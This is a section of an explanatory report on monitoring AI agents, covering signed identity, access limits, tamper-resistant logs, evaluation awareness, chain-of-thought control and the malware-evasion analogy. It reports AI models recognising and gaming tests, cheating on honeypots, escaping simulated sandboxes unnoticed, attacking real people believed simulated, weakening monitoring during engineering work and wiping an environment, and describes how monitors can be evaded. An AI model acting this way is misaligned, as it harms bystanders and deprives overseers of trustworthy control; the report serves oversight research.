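The specialists also warned that an agent may not need to disguise its behaviour. People check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, and may gradually let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. If nobody reads the monitor's alarms, the agent can evade oversight without any effort.

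### Signed identity

A defender can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the agent to prove who operates it. Cryptographic signing does this with two linked keys:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which the operator publishes.
2. For each request to a website, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the address of the site and the time.
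3. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature.

If the signature check succeeds, whoever signed the request had the private key, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. An impostor can copy an agent's name or typing rhythm, but can't produce a valid signature without the key. An expiry time in the signed part limits how long a copied request remains usable. Signatures also keep working when ordinary updates change the agent's model, harness or writing style, whereas those updates make a behavioural detector less reliable.

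A properly signed agent can still follow harmful instructions, so the signature doesn't prove that the agent behaves well. It does let the website identify which operator to block or complain to afterwards.

A missing signature proves even less, because people don't sign their requests either. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 visits come from agents, and 60 of those agents sign. The website can set the 60 aside, leaving 900 people and 40 unsigned agents. If a behavioural detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 91% of its alarms would be correct on the original 1,000 visits, but only 80% on the remaining 940, because agents make up a smaller share of them. The remaining agents are also more likely to be disguised, because their operators chose not to sign. Signing therefore leaves fewer agents to find by their behaviour, but can make each of them harder to identify with confidence.

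Signing was still voluntary in 2026 and far from universal. Amazon complained that Comet and Muse did not even declare their names. An operator has little reason to sign if a website would block its agent once it recognised it. Websites could change that by rewarding signed agents, for example with access to pages that unsigned visitors can't use.

Canale and Soulis also point out that proposals for agent identifiers and activity logs assume that agents cooperate. The employees' agents they were looking for don't, often because their developers never thought to make them do so. They add that their detector would be more reliable if more agents declared themselves.

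### Access limits and protected records

A public website can't require a signature from every visitor without turning away its human customers, but a company can require one on its own systems, where it decides who gets an account. If the customer database accepts only approved credentials, an agent without one can't read it, even if its typing looks human.

In the earlier cost model, such limits mainly reduce ΔU, the evader's gain from getting through. An agent that evades the monitor but can read only ten customer records has much less to gain than one that can read them all. For company agents, Bollinger and colleagues list controls including role-based permissions, request caps, and human approval for certain actions. These controls also restrict honest agents, which slows the defender's own work.

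Access limits fail when an agent's legitimate permissions are broad enough to let it do harm. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that had a routine fix to make in December 2025. By their account, it deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent did not need to disguise its actions, because its permissions allowed every step. Narrower permissions could have prevented the outage, but someone would have had to decide beforehand that the agent should not be able to delete the environment.

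Records that the agent can't alter help after the event. An agent that keeps its own log may be able to leave things out. Bollinger and colleagues describe tools that instead record activity in the core of the operating system, including which files an agent opens and which programs it starts. An agent that can change its own log would still find these records hard to tamper with. They can show that an agent copied the database even when its written summary mentions only a routine check.

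Someone still has to notice the copying among everything else in the record. An automated search again relies on patterns in behaviour, with the same risk of false alarms. But a protected record gives the defender more time, because a later detector can search it for evaders that today's detector missed. Any disguised sessions it finds can become training examples.

These protections depend on who controls the machine. Canale and Soulis say that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat a detector on an employee's computer, and they recommend removing those rights. A company running agents on its own servers can keep the permissions and records out of the agents' reach. A shop visited by a stranger's agent has no access to the machine the agent runs on. It can control only what happens on its own site, such as which accounts may buy and which payment cards it accepts.

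## Whether models know the cues and can control their own behaviour

Most of the disguises described so far came from people who could edit an agent's software, look at the results and try again. A model trying to disguise itself would have much less control and feedback. It works inside a harness that someone else built, often keeps no memory of earlier sessions, and may never learn that a monitor flagged it.

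For a model to evade a monitor deliberately, four things have to be true:

1. The model recognises that someone may be watching.
2. It knows which cues the monitor relies on.
3. It can change those cues and still complete its task.
4. It has a reason to.

During 2026, researchers repeatedly measured how often models recognise tests and how well they control their written reasoning. But researchers have hardly studied what models know about detectors, and they can't fully explain the few cases in which a model acted against its monitor.

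### Recognising a test

Some models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The ability to recognise safety tests has spread quickly to Chinese models. In June, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had scored 60% for evaluation awareness in tests by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

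A model that suspects a test may not do anything about it. Anthropic looks for cases where it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's sense of being tested shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. (The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so they can't be combined.)

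One small experiment suggests that newer models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one honeypot. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flaw in its scoring.

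If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, the monitor has deterred it in that session, and the model hasn't evaded it. The harm comes later, if people use the test results to predict what the model does when it doesn't think anyone is watching.

The 96% is also a recall figure, which is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's 1,000,000 sessions are tests, and that the model classifies 96% of the tests and 10% of the real sessions as tests. Only 960 of the roughly 100,900 sessions it classifies as tests, or about 1%, would be tests. If it misbehaved only in the other sessions, it would behave well unnecessarily in 99,900 real sessions and could still be caught in the 40 tests it missed. *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), can be used to estimate both rates because it includes transcripts of real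 use as well as of the evaluations that AI companies report.

Models sometimes mistake reality for a test, and this can be dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who weren't involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So a model's written remark that it is in a test may be a poor guide even to what it would say if asked.

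A model that can tell tests from real work still doesn't know whether a monitor is reading its session, because companies monitor real work too. Even if it knew, it would have to work out what the monitor can see, how often it checks and what score triggers an alarm. Gemini 4 Argon's remark was a guess about only the first of these.

### Knowing what the monitor looks for

Being told what a test measures seems to affect models more than being told that there is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for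 changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

Models also guess what a test is for, and wrong guesses seem to hurt them. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is consistent with this, because the added sentence identified the task as a benchmark and stated what it measured.

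By analogy, knowing what a monitor looks for would probably help a model more than knowing only that a monitor exists. But Hsu and Arnesen supplied the information themselves, and they measured the agents' decisions rather than whether a detector raised an alarm.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model could get such information from published research on detectors. This research describes how particular agents type, scroll and word their commit messages, and language models presumably train on papers like these. However, a paper about a model's habits can appear only after the model exists, so the model can't have learned about those habits from the paper during its original training. Its successor might learn about them, but by then the habits may have changed, as they did within months in Ghaleb's data.

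Papers also describe the researchers' own detectors, and website operators have no reason to publish which features theirs weigh most. A model would have to guess, and the obvious guess can be wrong. Even with detectors they had built themselves, Choudhary and colleagues wrongly expected the rhythm of a model's reasoning to matter, and a model that made the same guess would have changed the wrong feature.

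A model that doesn't already know the cues can't easily find them by trial and error if the monitor logs its flags without revealing them, because the model gets no feedback to learn from.

Cues to misconduct are easier to guess than cues to identity. A model doesn't need research to know that copying a customer database looks suspicious. It might also have a fair idea of what another language model would flag, since both learned from similar text, though this too is conjecture. So models probably know most about the cues that are hardest to remove, because those are part of the misconduct, and least about incidental ones, such as the time between keystrokes, which an operator can change in the harness.

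### Controlling what the written reasoning shows

In March 2026, the evidence on models' self-control was reassuring for defenders. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the written reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

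Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. They also complied less when they reasoned for longer. This would make evasion harder on difficult tasks, which tend to need long reasoning.

Control has since risen from 16.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra for reasoning of the same length, according to the trade site Forkast. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning had a recall below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Astra's predecessor.

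AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. But 凤凰网科技 reports that the models were following explicit instructions, and that AISI has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. Models that can do this when instructed may never do it unprompted.

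In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how the way OpenAI builds its models affects their ability to control their written reasoning and to solve problems without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text generated by other models could both increase control. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity.

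Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.) Lower perplexity means better prediction. Lowering it would plausibly improve unwritten reasoning, because predicting the answer that follows a problem is easier for a model that can work the answer out on the spot. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning go together. If they do, developers can't easily avoid the problem, since lowering perplexity is the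 main purpose of the first stage of training.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's results from March, but the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. OpenAI found that one small open model's control fell more than tenfold as it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues say only that such training *can* increase control. They call both of their measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

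When a model reasons without writing, a monitor that reads reasoning loses its evidence, whether or not the model is trying to hide anything. AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for any earlier model was about 6 minutes.

These figures suggest how much task performance a model would lose by evading monitors. If some misconduct takes more planning than the model can do without writing, the model has to write the plan down, give it up, or keep it out of its written reasoning, which gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful against misconduct that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. But the amount a model can do without writing grew more than sixfold from the earlier models to Astra, so any such limit may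 not last long.

### Controlling actions and timing

A monitor can also check only a model's actions, not its reasoning, which is closer to reading a behavioural signature. AISI asked models to escape simulated sandboxes under this type of monitor. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

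The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. If other models refused at different rates, the comparison between models is also less clear than it looks. The monitor caught nearly every case in which escaping took the most complicated actions, so the models evaded it most often when they had the least to conceal.

None of these tests covered typing rhythm, pointer movement or browser details. A model that can control its written reasoning can probably control other text, such as commit messages, because it produces both in the same way. It may not be able to control its timing, which depends partly on the computers that run it.

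Models have less control over the traces left by their harness. Claude for Chrome, for example, typed at a speed impossible for a human even when it followed an instruction to type. So a model could fully control the words it writes and still be recognisable from how it enters them into a form.

### Ability and inclination

A model that could evade a monitor might never try. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra has far more control over what its reasoning shows. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, in which models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

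Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 of every million sessions and its monitor misses 10% of those cases. A newer model misbehaves in 10 of every million, but its monitor misses 60% of those.

| | Cases of misconduct | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Newer model | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The newer model does less undetected harm, even with a much weaker monitor. But the company sees only the middle column, where misconduct appears to have fallen by a factor of more than 20, when it has fallen by a factor of 10. If the newer model had misbehaved as often as the older one, the company would have caught 40 cases and might still have seen this as an improvement. It is harder to tell how inclined models are to misbehave when they are harder to monitor.

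The limited evidence on inclination is mixed. Mythos 5.2's refusals count in its favour, since AISI asked it to attempt the escape and tested a version with the safeguards turned off. However, it suspected a test in nearly every run and may have refused for that reason.

Under Anthropic's principles, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it. Anthropic's scores for evaluation awareness count cases in which such a suspicion influenced a choice, so if the scores are right, Mythos 5.2 often fell short of this standard.

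Incidents have also occurred outside tests. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that two agents at OpenAI weakened the monitoring of AI systems during ordinary engineering work, and that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they may have a tendency to avoid it. OpenAI plans to distinguish between these explanations by running paired tests, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal states. 凤凰网科技 reports that the agents' reasoning remained readable in incidents of this kind, which is some evidence against a concealed plan.

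AISI's Jordan Taylor wrote in a personal comment in May 2026, before Astra's release, that AIs which deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught", for example because they reveal it in their reasoning or admit it. Taylor also warned that oversight might be on "easy-mode" compared with what was coming.

AISI has tried to measure inclination more directly. It placed four Claude models in a simulated AI company, asked them to help with safety research, and looked for sabotage. Such tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would in real use.

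### The comparison with malware

A model might not need a hidden motive at all. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, compare AI agents with malware that looks for signs of analysis before it acts. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent works over many steps and can use its tools to learn about its surroundings.
2. Those surroundings include whatever evaluates it, and an evaluation may leave signs, such as artificial files or unusual delays.
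3. Developers prefer models that appear safe, so appearing safe is useful to a model.
4. Training and selection may therefore produce agents whose behaviour depends on signs of evaluation.
5. If so, the agents' behaviour in tests is no longer a reliable guide to their behaviour in use.

Aonzo and colleagues use "evasion" for any such dependence, whether it comes from malicious intent or a quirk of training. They stress that they are not calling agents malware. By their definition, a model can evade an evaluation without understanding it or having a stable goal, so the fourth condition in the list at the start of this section is not necessary.

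Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Other researchers found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and that this kind of awareness grew with model size. The component abilities therefore exist, but the models with triggers misbehaved because someone had trained them to, and Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge that these were controlled demonstrations.

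The comparison between malware and AI models is strongest on selection. Malware authors can test a program against antivirus software and release the version that passes, and AI developers also release versions of their models that pass tests. AI developers, unlike malware authors, want the result to be safe, but both procedures could favour something that only looks harmless during testing.

The comparison with malware is weaker on the direction of the effect. Malware behaves well in the laboratory and badly outside it, but Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse in OpenAI's agents, which handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in real work. The tests are still unrepresentative, as Aonzo and colleagues would predict, but an agent trying to look safe would behave better in tests.

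Malware also has an author who decided what it should do and when it should stay inactive. A model that suspects it is in a test is guessing, and its guess may differ between runs and may be badly wrong, as the attack on real people showed.

Defenders have an advantage with a model that they lack with malware, because the developer owns the model and can rerun it, retrain it and read signals from inside it while it works, as OpenAI does with its activation probes. But an analyst who takes malware apart may find the instruction that checks for a sandbox, and defenders can't find such a check in a model the same way because no single line of code contains it.

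For behavioural signatures, the largest difference is between passing a test and evading a monitor in use. Aonzo and colleagues discuss both, and note that skilled attackers also learn to blend into normal activity after they get in, but nearly all the evidence they cite for AI models concerns tests. An agent that behaves well in a test and badly afterwards still has to get past whatever monitors its real work, and recognising the test does not help it change its typing rhythm or hide a copied database.

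Their recommendations would make both kinds of evasion harder. They suggest running the same task in several harnesses and reporting the worst result. The standard for fingerprint and face scanners similarly requires a separate error rate for each type of fake. Testers could also give agents realistic systems in which normally irreversible actions have no effect, and repeat their audits at unpredictable times after release.

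They would also treat an agent's attempts to examine its surroundings, such as repeatedly checking the system's properties or timing, as a warning sign. This is itself a behavioural signature, and like others it produces false alarms. Honest coding agents regularly inspect the computers they work on to see what software is installed.
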